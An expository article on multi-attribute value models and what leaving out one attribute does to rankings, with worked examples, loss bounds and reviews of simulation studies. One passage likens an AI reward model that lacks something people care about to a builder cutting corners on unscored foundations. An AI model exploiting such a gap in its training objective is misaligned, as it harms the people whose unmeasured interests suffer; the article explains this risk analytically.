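# What Omitting One Attribute Does to a Multi-Attribute Value Model

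## Value models and what it means to leave an attribute out

A multi-attribute value model is a formula that turns an option's performance on several measures, called attributes, into one overall score. Decision analysts build such models for choices in which every option is good in some respects and poor in others, such as where to put an airport, which compounds a drug company should develop, or which applicants should get a scholarship. Many of these models fit on one sheet of paper, but *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes one with 134 attributes, which analysts built in the 1990s to compare 43 concepts for US Air Force systems. Practitioners call the field multi-criteria decision analysis, and its standard model is a weighted sum.

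Even a list of 134 attributes can lack one that matters. The effect of that omission on the recommendation depends on how the model works, so this section describes the model's parts first.

### How analysts build the model

An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve. For a summer holiday, in an example from Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, the objectives might be to see a new part of the country, to do things outdoors and to keep the cost down. The analyst pairs each objective with an attribute, a measured quantity that shows how well an option meets it, such as the price in pounds. (Many texts use "criterion" for either.)

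*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) works through a choice among five houses on four attributes. The table gives Morton's data, with the scores rescaled from 0–100 to 0–1. The last column is calculated from the scores and weights.

| | Cost | Closeness to centre | Character | Size | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | £220,000: 0 | Zone A: 1 | Yes: 1 | 600 sq ft: 0.67 | 0.560 |
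| House 2 | £180,000: 0.50 | Zone B: 0.70 | Yes: 1 | 600 sq ft: 0.67 | 0.653 |
| House 3 | £130,000: 0.95 | Zone C: 0 | No: 0 | 700 sq ft: 1 | 0.547 |
| House 4 | £120,000: 1 | Zone C: 0 | No: 0 | 500 sq ft: 0 | 0.377 |
| House 5 | £180,000: 0.50 | Zone B: 0.70 | No: 0 | 600 sq ft: 0.67 | 0.540 |
| Weight | 0.377 | 0.321 | 0.113 | 0.189 | |

Each attribute has a range from its worst level, which scores 0, to its best, which scores 1. The buyer's judgment sets the scores in between. For price, the score need not rise evenly as the price falls. A price of £180,000 is only 40% of the way down from £220,000 to £120,000, but it scores 0.50 because this buyer values price reductions most at the expensive end of the range. To find the price that scores 0.50, the analyst asks the buyer which price would make the drop from £220,000 to that price feel as valuable as the drop from that price to £120,000.

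The weights are harder to get right. To set them, Morton asks the buyer to imagine owning a house that is worst on every attribute, and a fairy godmother who offers to move one attribute from its worst level to its best. This buyer would choose the price cut first, then the move to the centre, then the extra space, then character. The buyer next says how much each swing from worst to best is worth as a fraction of the most valuable one (1.00 for cost, 0.85 for closeness, 0.50 for size, 0.30 for character). Dividing each fraction by their total gives weights that sum to 1.

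A weight is therefore an exchange rate between ranges and has no meaning apart from them. Price may matter a great deal to a car buyer, but it should get a small weight if the five cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, and a larger one if they differ by £2,000. This example comes from *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, which also describes a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their list toasts evenly, and the attribute ends up with 15 points out of 100. People do not make this correction by themselves. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer 1995), the weights that people gave by rating "importance" directly did not respond to the range. So knowing that a model omits "something very important" is not enough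 to know how much weight is missing.

With scores and weights in hand, the additive model is

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is option a's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. House 2 gets 0.377 × 0.50 + 0.321 × 0.70 + 0.113 × 1 + 0.189 × 0.67, or 0.653, and wins. It is best on nothing except character, where it ties with House 1, but it is decent on everything.

### When adding is legitimate

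The sum requires mutual preferential independence, which means that the amount of one attribute a decision maker would give up for more of another does not depend on the levels of the rest. Smith and Dyer restate the classical result that, with three or more attributes, an additive model of someone's preferences exists if and only if this condition holds. People often reveal that the condition fails in how they talk about their preferences. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, tells analysts to take notice when a stakeholder will not compare two things because "it depends" on another.

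A house buyer might want a park and a swimming pool nearby, but care much less about the pool once there is a park. Adding points for both would overrate a house that has both. Morton would replace the pair with the value behind them, having somewhere to exercise. Correlation between attributes does not break the condition. Cars with plush interiors tend to cost more, yet people can say how much they like an interior without knowing the price.

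Adding up points works even worse for health. Suppose a treatment's value depends on the years of life it adds and the quality of health in those years. If it adds no years, it is worth nothing whatever the quality, so no fixed number of points for good health can be right. Health economists multiply length by quality instead. Omitting a term from a sum leaves the other terms as they were, but a factor near zero brings a whole product close to zero, so a model that omits that factor can give a high score to something worthless.

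Even when preferential independence holds, the scores can be wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine a decision maker whose value is health quality, times the square root of years lived, times a function of consumption. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so an additive model exists. If asked for the quality level halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, this person would naturally answer 0.6. But the correct midpoint for the additive model is about 0.45, the level at which each of the two steps is worth the same sacrifice in years. Adding up scores based on the natural answers may therefore rank options incorrectly. The common practice of scoring attributes one at a time assumes something about strength of preference in addition to preferential independence, so the "full" model used as the benchmark in studies of omission is itself an approximation.

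### Complete, but short

Textbooks agree fairly well on what a set of objectives should look like. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, by Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, summarizes the criteria. The set should cover every important consequence (completeness), be brief (conciseness), count nothing twice (non-redundancy), allow measurement, and be understandable. Preferential independence should also hold if the analyst plans to use an additive model.

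Completeness and conciseness conflict almost by definition, because each new objective adds an attribute to measure for every option, a range to settle and a swing to weigh. Lists still grow because stakeholders want the detail they know from their own field included, ecologists bring their monitoring indicators, some people push for objectives that favour the option they like, and analysts are reluctant to refuse. Many minor objectives can together override a major one, partly because dividing an objective into parts tends to raise its total weight (the splitting bias). But shortening the list can remove the information that separates the options, or merge several concerns into one too broad to score. The 2009 manual puts the usual number of criteria between six and twenty, with upwards of a hundred for something like a nuclear waste site, but states that there is no rule.

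Leaving an attribute out is often deliberate and sensible. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their founding 1976 textbook, rightly proposed asking whether the best course of action could change if the objective were absent. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues suspect that few analysts ask this, because answering it in one's head is difficult and error-prone, and answering it properly requires building the model the analyst hoped to avoid. They suggest two easier questions, how much the objective matters in general and how much the options differ on it. An objective that rates low on either becomes a candidate for removal.

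If the options do not differ on an attribute, deleting it changes no ranking. The manual warns that options added later may differ on it, so the omission is harmless only for the current set of options.

### How an attribute goes missing

In the simplest case, deletion with rescaling, the analyst drops attribute k and divides each remaining weight by 1 − wₖ so that the weights again sum to 1. Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, so the new ranking is the same as ranking by the old total without attribute k's term, and the trade-offs among the remaining attributes stay as the decision maker stated them.

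Alternatively, the analyst drops the attribute and asks for the weights again. A perfectly consistent house buyer would give the same ratios as before, since the swings in cost, closeness and size have not changed, but real people probably would not. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews experiments in which the average weight of an objective across a large group drifted towards 1/n, where n is the number of objectives, and in which the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest rose as the list grew. People may also express the missing concern through another attribute. A buyer with nowhere to record character might put extra weight on closeness if the old houses are in the centre, which could partly correct for the omission or make its effect worse. An objective that nobody thought of is also an example of this case,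 because the decision maker set all the other weights without it. The father in the toaster story first buys a toaster on two criteria, even toasting and the risk of burnt fingers, and learns when he gets home that a warming rack would have been useful.

A subtler problem is substitution, where the objective stays in the model but the attribute beside it measures something else. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural attributes, such as money, from constructed ones, such as a star rating, and from proxies. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of the ultimate objective. For example, tonnes of emissions might stand in for cases of illness. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert describe a pollution-control experiment in which participants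 gave the emissions level more weight than its connection with illness warranted. A proxy can therefore distort a model both through a poor link to the objective and through a weight that is too high. This situation is common, and *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* starts from the observation that decision makers often receive a ready-made list of attributes with no chance to consider what they really care about.

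### Measuring the damage

Researchers commonly use three measures of how much an omission matters. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the reduced model, which lacks the attribute, ranks the same option first as the full model. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* applied this measure to a different simplification, formulas that replace exact weights with a ranking of the attributes. Value loss is the full model's score for its own top option minus its score for the reduced model's top option. Rank correlation compares the two models' complete orderings, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

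Morton's houses show how differently these behave. Take the four-attribute model as correct, and delete one attribute at a time with rescaling:

| Attribute deleted | Its weight | House now first | Value loss | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.377 | House 1 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Closeness | 0.321 | House 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Size | 0.189 | House 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Character | 0.113 | House 3 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

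The hit rate is one in four. Character has the lowest weight, yet omitting it loses more value than omitting cost, which has over three times its weight. Without character, House 3 narrowly outscores House 2, 0.617 to 0.609, so the buyer chooses House 3 and loses value equal to nearly all of character's weight. Size weighs more than character, but omitting it loses no value.

Hit rate counts a mistaken choice between two nearly equal options the same as a ruinous mistake. Rank correlation gives the bottom of the order as much influence as the top. Deleting cost gives the highest correlation in the table but puts the wrong house first, while deleting size changes the order more but still puts the right house first. Value loss is the closest measure to what someone choosing a single option cares about. However, it ignores the rest of the order, which matters to an agency that will fund ten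 projects, and an average over many cases can hide a rare large loss. Its unit also depends on the attribute ranges. Here, 0.11 is 11% of the difference in value between an imaginary house that is worst on every attribute and one that is best on every attribute. All of these measures assume that the full model is correct.

### Graceful and catastrophic degradation

Value loss also doesn't show whether the chosen option is better than doing nothing. The zero of the overall scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, as the Government Analysis Function insists. A loss of 0.3 might leave the decision maker well ahead of where they started, or behind it. To find out, the analyst has to include doing nothing as an option. For problems other than picking a single option, Morton recommends giving that baseline a score of zero and anything worse a negative score.

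Degradation from omitting an attribute is graceful if value loss stays roughly in proportion to the attribute's weight, however hard anyone optimises the reduced model. It is catastrophic if value loss grows with optimisation until the result is worse than the baseline of leaving things as they were. Optimising harder means searching through more options, or more extreme ones, for the highest score under the reduced model. Some cases fit neither definition, because the loss can grow for a while and then level off with the result still better than the baseline.

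A buyer choosing among five houses has little room to optimise. As long as the options and ranges stay fixed, deleting an attribute and rescaling the other weights can never lose more value than the deleted attribute's weight. But the buyer might instead give the four-attribute model to a builder and order whichever house scores highest. Foundations aren't in the model because all five houses on the market had sound ones, so the builder can save money on them without lowering the score. Foundations would have had a weight close to zero among those five houses, but that weight doesn't measure how much the buyer could lose on the new one.

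A learned AI objective is a scoring rule that developers train on data instead of writing by hand. One common form is a reward model, which developers train on human judgments of an AI system's outputs and then use as the target for training the system. If those judgments miss something that people care about, the score lacks an attribute. Training searches an enormous range of possible outputs for high scores, which is much more like ordering a house from a builder than choosing among five houses.

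## How much an omission can cost when the options are fixed

With fixed options and ranges, the value lost by omitting an attribute is at most that attribute's weight, because the reduced model still values the other attributes correctly. The reduced model can therefore rank another option above the best one only if that option is better on the remaining attributes, and that advantage offsets part of the loss on the missing one.

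### The bound

Call the truly best option a* and the option that the reduced model picks a′. With attribute k deleted, the model ranks the options by V(a) − wₖvₖ(a). Since a′ comes first in that ranking,

V(a′) − wₖvₖ(a′) ≥ V(a*) − wₖvₖ(a*),

and rearranging the terms gives a limit on the value loss:

V(a*) − V(a′) ≤ wₖ(vₖ(a*) − vₖ(a′)).

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference in brackets is at most 1, so the loss is at most wₖ. By the same steps, the loss from omitting several attributes is at most the sum of their weights.

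The actual loss equals the first limit minus the amount by which a′ beats a* on the remaining attributes. For a given weight, an omission therefore causes the largest loss when two options nearly tie on everything else. This is why deleting character from Morton's house model caused such a large loss. House 2 has character and House 3 has none, so the limit was the full weight of 0.113. House 3 was ahead by only 0.007 on the other three attributes, so the buyer lost 0.106.

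Here is a second example, with three designs for a clinic:

| | Cost | Access | Quality | Safety | Full score | Score without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | | |
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.735 |
| Option B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.695 | 0.676 |
| Option C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.605 | 0.553 |

B is best on the full model. Without safety, A ranks first, and choosing it loses 0.695 − 0.640 = 0.055. A and B differ by 0.7 on safety, so the loss could be at most 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. The actual loss is 0.05 smaller because A has a lower cost.

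The derivation assumes that the remaining weights keep their ratios. Suppose the analyst drops safety and asks for the weights again, and people give quality a weight of 0.6 and the other two attributes 0.2 each. C then ranks first, at a loss of 0.09, even though C is safer than B. The bound doesn't cover this loss because the new weights caused it.

A loss of 0.055 is also meaningful only if the scores measure how strongly people prefer things. Smith and Dyer note that analysts often assume this without saying so.

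### An option outside the old range

Suppose someone finds a fourth design, D, which scores 1 on cost, access and quality but −10 on safety. A score of −10 means that the drop from the old worst safety level to D's level matters ten times as much as the entire old range.

Without safety, D gets a perfect score of 1. On the full model it gets 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so choosing it over B loses 1.345, about nine times safety's weight. The first form of the bound still holds, since 0.15 × (0.8 + 10) = 1.62, which is more than 1.345. The last step fails because it assumed that two options could differ by at most 1 on any attribute. Each further point of lost safety adds another 0.15 to the loss, with no limit in the algebra. D also now scores below an imaginary option that is worst on all four of the old ranges.

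Even with a safety score of −1, which is outside the range, D would narrowly be the best of the four options on the full model. But the reduced model gives D the same perfect score whether its safety score is −1, −10 or −1,000. Analysts often test a recommendation by varying the weights, but that would not reveal the problem here. D is best on all three remaining attributes, so every set of positive weights selects it and the recommendation looks stable.

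An analyst who knows about safety can repair the model by widening the safety range. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, show how to adjust the weights for the opposite problem, in which six hypothetical nuclear waste sites covered only 22.5% of the range set for one attribute. They multiply each weight by the share of its range that the options cover, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If safety runs from −10 to 1, its range is eleven times as long, and the same method raises its weight from 0.15 to 0.66. On the new scale, the loss from choosing D is 0.54, which is back within the bound because the bound has risen to 0.66.

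Stillwell and Edwards say that the only full solution is to ask people for the weights again. Even that may not be enough, because in the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people changed their weights less than the theory requires when a range changed. If nobody thought of safety, nobody set a range for it, so there is no way to tell whether the missing weight is 0.15 or 0.66.

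### How closely the two rankings agree

The bound describes the worst case. For a more typical picture, suppose there are n equally weighted attributes, each with variance 1, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ across the options. Let T be the sum of all n scores and R the sum of the n − 1 that remain. Then

- the variance of T is n(1 + (n−1)ρ),
- the variance of R is (n−1)(1 + (n−2)ρ),
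- the covariance of R and T is (n−1)(1 + (n−1)ρ), because each remaining attribute has covariance 1 + (n−1)ρ with T.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the full and reduced totals:

r = √((n−1)/n) · √((1+(n−1)ρ)/(1+(n−2)ρ)).

When ρ is positive, the other attributes carry much of the missing information, and r is close to 1. When ρ is negative, options that score well on the remaining attributes tend to score poorly on the missing one. The table gives the results for five attributes. Its last two columns are for the average of the five scores, in standard deviations of a single attribute. The losses assume normally distributed scores and a choice among ten options.

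| ρ | Correlation r | Spread of full scores | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| −0.2 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The correlation between the full and reduced models falls much faster than the loss rises, and at the bottom of the table the loss starts to shrink again. With five attributes, the correlation between attributes, ρ, cannot go below −0.25. At that value, a gain on one attribute is offset by an equal total decrease on the others, so every option has the same full score. Close to that value, the reduced model ranks the options badly, but they are all worth about the same. So a low correlation between two models is not in itself evidence that using the wrong one loses much value.

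When weights are unequal, r depends on which attribute is omitted. For uncorrelated attributes with equal variances, r = √(1 − wₖ²/Σwᵢ²), so r depends on the square of the omitted weight, wₖ. With the clinic's weights, r would be 0.96 without safety and 0.74 without cost.

### Do wrong weights matter?

Deleting an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the long-running argument about whether weights matter applies to omissions too. In the 1970s several psychologists argued that weights hardly matter. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights predicted outcomes better than human judges. In the best-known version of this argument, Dawes and Corrigan (1974) built 10,000 such models for each of five data sets, choosing the weights at random except for their signs, which they set so that more of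 a desirable quality raised the score.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews several prediction tasks, including one in which judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores and peer ratings. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Random weights reached 0.51, equal weights reached 0.60, and regression weights reached 0.57 when tested on new data. Dawes says the problem has a "flat maximum", meaning that weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same output. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

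Howard Wainer generalised the argument in his 1976 article "Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind". For the argument to hold, all attributes must be scored so that more is better, and they should not be negatively correlated with one another.

*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) uses a general formula for how closely equal weights track any other set of weights. Setting the missing attribute's weight to zero in this formula gives the same r as above. Omitting one of five uncorrelated attributes leaves a squared correlation of 0.80. Newman gets about 0.79 for using equal weights on ten uncorrelated attributes whose true weights run from 1 to 10. By this measure, omitting one attribute in five is no worse than ignoring those differences in weight, which looks like a much more innocent error.

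This does not justify omitting attributes, because the studies that Dawes reviews all began with variables that somebody had good reason to include. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing variables but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict survival, but a regression on the features they had coded did. For Dawes and Corrigan, the skill lies in choosing the right variables and then adding them up, which makes the list of attributes more important and the weights less so.

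### Why real choices produce negative correlations

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the mathematics but denies that the second condition holds when people make decisions. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. People can reject a dominated option without a model, so the real choice is among the rest. With two attributes, if one remaining option is better than another on the first attribute, it must be worse on the second, or it would dominate. The rank correlation between the two attributes is therefore exactly −1.

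With more attributes, small losses on several can offset a gain on another, so the correlations between attributes are less negative. If all the correlations are equal, they cannot go below −1/(n−1) for n attributes, which is −0.14 for eight. McClelland simulated sets of undominated options and found that the average correlation was close to this minimum whatever the shape of the trade-off, except with two attributes. Across a Massachusetts school board's six ways of dividing a fixed budget among four subjects, the average correlation was −0.33, the minimum for four attributes.

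Stillwell and Edwards show the effect with eight cars, scored at random from 0 to 100 on four attributes. The correlation between the second and third attributes is 0.06 across all eight cars but −0.89 among the four that are not dominated. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scores 78.7, but equal weights select a car that scores 65.1 under the true weights. Deleting the first attribute and keeping the other weights in proportion selects the same car.

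How much does this matter for the final choice? McClelland imagines two attributes with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and options along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The best option scores 0.79. These are the losses from several ways of getting the weights wrong, including the two possible omissions:

| Weights used | Option chosen | True score | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.08 |
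| Reversed | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Second attribute omitted | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| First attribute omitted | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Omitting the minor attribute loses half as much value as giving it equal weight. McClelland proves that, on this curve, omission is the better of the two errors whenever the larger weight exceeds 0.71. When the trade-off is very sharp, omission is better unless the true weights are almost equal. This result is surprising, but it fits the paper's broader finding that rough weights usually do well as long as they put the attributes in the right order. Omitting an attribute ranks it last, which keeps the order right if it is the least important attribute but moves the most important one from first place to last.

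Stillwell and Edwards report that David Seaver found much the same in an unpublished 1973 simulation. Seaver's true weights for five attributes ran from 81 down to 1. Totals based on equal weights correlated 0.75 with the true totals among 1,000 options and 0.51 among the 100 undominated ones. With weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are wrong but in the right order, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96.

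Both sides used the same real case. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets and gave the policymakers' concerns equal weight. Dawes reports that the resulting bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and that the city adopted it. McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, whatever the weights. If the right weight for stopping power were 0.7, the equal-weights choice would score 0.45 and the best bullet 0.70.

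These claims are compatible because equal weights led to an option that was better than the status quo but might still have been far from the best available. The case also supports the earlier point about low correlations. The two attributes had a correlation of −0.98, but if equal weights were correct, deleting either one would have caused a loss of only 0.07.

McClelland's argument is strongest when someone has to choose a single option. A department admitting 50 of 200 applicants can reasonably take someone even if another applicant dominates them, so the correlations among all applicants matter in that case, as Dawes assumes. Real option sets are also less extreme than McClelland's curves. When Stillwell and Edwards reanalysed seven school desegregation plans for Los Angeles, none of which was dominated, equal weights changed much of the ranking but still put the same plan first.

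Newman's data covered 24 cars that the Automobile Club of Southern California had scored on 11 weighted attributes. A Volvo ranked first under the club's weights, with 68 points. Equal weights would have put a BMW first, which had 59 points on the club's scale, a loss of nine points. The club deliberately left out price because it wanted an ideal design free of cost constraints. When the cars are ranked by price per point, the Volvo falls from first to twentieth and a Mercedes falls from second to last. For someone buying a car, omitting price could easily have mattered more than using equal weights.

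### When one attribute is essential to the others

The analysis so far assumes that the attributes' values can be added. Suppose instead that safety multiplies the value of the other attributes, because an unsafe clinic has to close and its low cost and good access are then worth nothing. Write the value as V(a) = s(a) · M(a), where s is the safety score and M is the score on the other three attributes. The original three clinics now score 0.07, 0.54 and 0.50. B is still the best, and a model without safety still picks A, but the loss is 0.47 instead of 0.055, even though the attribute scores are the same and no option is outside the old range.

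A bound still exists, but it has a different form. The reduced model picks the option with the highest M, so M(a*) ≤ M(a′), and therefore

V(a*) − V(a′) ≤ (s(a*) − s(a′)) · M(a′).

M(a′), the reduced model's score for the option it chooses, replaces the fixed weight wₖ, so the possible loss increases with that score. If scores range from 0 to 1, the loss can approach 1.

There are cases between a sum and a product. Wendt (1973), in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*, sets out a general model by Ralph Keeney, which in this notation is

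1 + cV(a) = Π(1 + cwᵢvᵢ(a)).

The constant c controls how strongly the attributes interact. As c approaches zero the model becomes additive, and when c is positive, improving one attribute adds more value if the others are good. If three attributes each have wᵢ = 0.05, c must be about 58 for an option that is best on all of them to score 1. Moving one attribute from worst to best then adds 0.05 if the other two are at their worst, but 0.76 if both are at their best. An analyst who measured the attribute's importance among poor options would badly underestimate the loss from omitting it in a choice among good ones.

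Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, used 1,000 randomly generated options to test how well an additive model approximates a value that is not additive. When the true value included interactions between pairs of attributes, its correlation with a simple sum was 0.99 for nine attributes. When it included the product of all the attributes, the correlation was 0.68 for six attributes and 0.48 for nine. Linear models are therefore good approximations when interactions are mild, but not when some attributes are essential to all the others.

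If every factor is positive, taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, log s + log M. There is still no fixed limit, because log s falls without bound as s approaches zero. An essential attribute therefore behaves like safety in the case of design D, where the range has no lower bound.

Sometimes an analyst can avoid the problem by redefining the attributes. In Fischer's example of a bundle of clothing, the numbers of left and right shoes do not contribute additively to value, but the number of pairs may well do so. This redefinition works only if the analyst has listed both kinds of shoe. An analyst who had listed only right shoes would have no reason to count pairs, and would give the top score to a thousand right shoes with no left shoes to match.

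## Studies that delete attributes from simulated and real decision models

The algebra limits how much damage an omission can do, but how often an omission does any damage depends on the scores and weights in actual decisions. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied this by deleting part of a complete model and comparing the recommendations before and after. Barron and Kleinmuntz wrote on attribute completeness in 1986, and Barron followed in 1987 with a paper on how missing attributes influence the selection of a best option. Barron (1988), in *Limits and extensions of equal weights in additive multiattribute models*, cites the 1987 paper alongside Dawes's defence of rough weights, so missing attributes and rough weights were discussed in the same literature early on.

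Some researchers simulate decisions on a computer, so they can generate as many cases as they want. Others use models that analysts built for real clients, which are few in number but contain data from actual decisions.

### Decision makers invented by a computer

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true ranking of the options because the program generates their scores at random and assigns preferences to an imaginary decision maker. The program then builds a model that an analyst might build for this person, with deliberate faults such as a missing attribute, and measures how far the model's ranking departs from the true one. Repeating this with new random draws shows how much each fault changes the ranking on average.

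Stewart (1996) simulated choices among a limited number of options, none of which dominated another. This is a fairly demanding test, since McClelland had shown that attributes tend to be negatively correlated in such sets. The simulated decision makers' preferences fitted an additive model over an ideal set of attributes. Stewart then left attributes out, confounded some with others and made the decision makers' answers inconsistent.

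The additive models still identified the true order well, provided the faults were moderate and enough effort went into modelling how the value of an improvement changes along the range. (Morton's house buyer, for example, valued price cuts most at the expensive end.) An earlier simulation, *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support*, also concluded that analysts need to model these changes in value. Stewart was more worried about reference points, the levels from which people judge a result as a gain or a loss, because the type of question an analyst asks can shift them.

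Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, a thesis that Stewart supervised, extends the method to options whose results depend on uncertain events. Each option has a score on every attribute in each of 50 scenarios. Each option's baseline scores sum to 1, so no option dominates another in the status quo scenario. This rule also makes it harder for a model with a missing attribute to perform well, because if seven interchangeable attributes have a fixed total, each pair has a correlation of −1/6, the lowest possible average correlation among seven attributes.

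In one experiment, Durbach omits zero, one or two attributes and combines this with three other faults: violations of preferential independence, shifted reference points, and value curves that the analyst replaces with a few straight segments. The table gives the results for four kinds of model. "True rank" is the average position in the true order of the option that the model ranked first, so a perfect model would score 1.

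| What the model uses | True rank, no added faults | True rank, with faults | Rank correlation, no added faults | Rank correlation, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 1.47 | 3.25 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Expected scores | 2.74 | 4.00 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| The most likely scenarios | 4.25 | 4.79 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| No treatment of risk | 5.25 | 5.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The large fall from 0.94 to 0.62 comes from all four faults together. Omissions and violations of independence were the two most significant, while shifts in the reference points, which had worried Stewart, had less consistent effects. The crude curves also contributed to the fall. The average true rank in the first row was 2.99 with four segments per curve and 3.55 with a single straight line.

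Another of Durbach's experiments can be used to estimate the effect of a single omission. Errors of about 0.05 in the weights lowered the average true rank of the same model's choice from 1.53 to 1.97, and errors of about 0.1 lowered it to 2.90. Deleting one of seven equally weighted attributes and rescaling the rest changes the weights slightly more than an error of 0.05 on each of the seven would (a distance of 0.15, against 0.13), so one omission should lower the choice by roughly half a place. The estimate is crude because an omission puts most of its error on one attribute, but it suggests that omitting one average attribute is a much smaller problem than the table's first row implies.

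Robustness can be a sign of a poor model. As the bottom row shows, the faults barely affected the model that ignored risk, mainly because it had so little accuracy to lose. The best model lost the most, but even with all the faults it chose better options than the model that ignored risk did with none. Durbach concludes that simplifying the preferences does less harm than simplifying the uncertainty. An analyst with limited time might therefore do better to study what could happen to the options than to look for a seventh or eighth attribute, at least if the missing one is of ordinary importance.

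Replacing each curve with one straight line did only modest harm in Durbach's simulation, but Durbach reports that Stewart got extremely poor results from models with this fault. Durbach says this is probably because Stewart simulated four shapes of curve and the thesis used only one, which is fairly close to a straight line. Results for omitted attributes could also differ between simulations, because they depend on the correlations and weights each designer chose. A figure such as 0.62 therefore applies to Durbach's simulated decisions and might be quite different for others.

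### How the analyst obtained the weights

If an attribute was missing from the start, the analyst obtained the other weights without it, and the weighting method can matter a great deal.

In *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996), Fry, Rinks and Ringuest simulated decisions in which relevant attributes were missing when the analyst asked about preferences, and in which the answers also contained errors. They found that how well a model predicted the decision maker's preferences depended on the procedure used to produce it.

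For example, suppose a tenant cares about low rent, daylight and quiet, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the analyst doesn't know the tenant cares about quiet. Cheap flats in this city tend to be noisy, so low rent and quiet have a correlation of −0.8. Daylight is uncorrelated with both, and all three scores have the same variance.

One analyst asks the tenant to compare swings in rent and daylight, and learns that rent matters twice as much. Another asks the tenant to visit some flats and rate each as a whole, then fits weights to the ratings by regression. The tenant marks down the cheap flats for their noise, so the regression gives low rent a weight of only 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08, against 0.2 for daylight. As a statement of what the tenant wants, this is badly wrong. It predicts better all the same:

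| | Correlation with the tenant's true scores, same city | Correlation in a city where rent and noise are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from comparing swings | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weights from rating whole flats | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The regression weights do better in the first city because cheap flats there tend to be noisier, so the weight on rent partly accounts for noise. In the second city, cheap flats are no noisier than others, so the same weight is misleading. Which procedure copes better with a missing attribute therefore depends on whether the model will face the same sort of options again. If a model compensates for a missing attribute through correlations, tests on familiar options may not reveal the omission.

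*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* uses simulation to compare two ways of modeling preferences when a decision maker is given a fixed list of attributes. One is to weight the attributes directly. The other is to ask what the person wants, model how the attributes contribute to each of those objectives, and then weight the objectives. The simulated decision makers expressed their preferences with less error under the second approach, unless there were only a few attributes and objectives. The paper doesn't test deleting attributes, but it supports working out the objectives even when someone else has supplied the attributes.

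### Deleting objectives from real applications

Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, applied the test to models of real decisions in fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They compared each model containing all the objectives originally identified with models containing only some of them, using measures of the top choice, value loss and rank order. The damage varied widely, depending mainly on the correlations between attributes, how competitive and spread out the options were, and how unequally the model divided weight among the attributes.

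The correlations have the effect that the formula in the last section predicts. Deleting an attribute changes the winner only if that attribute's contribution to the winner's lead over some rival is larger than the lead itself, as character's was when House 2 beat House 3 in Morton's example.

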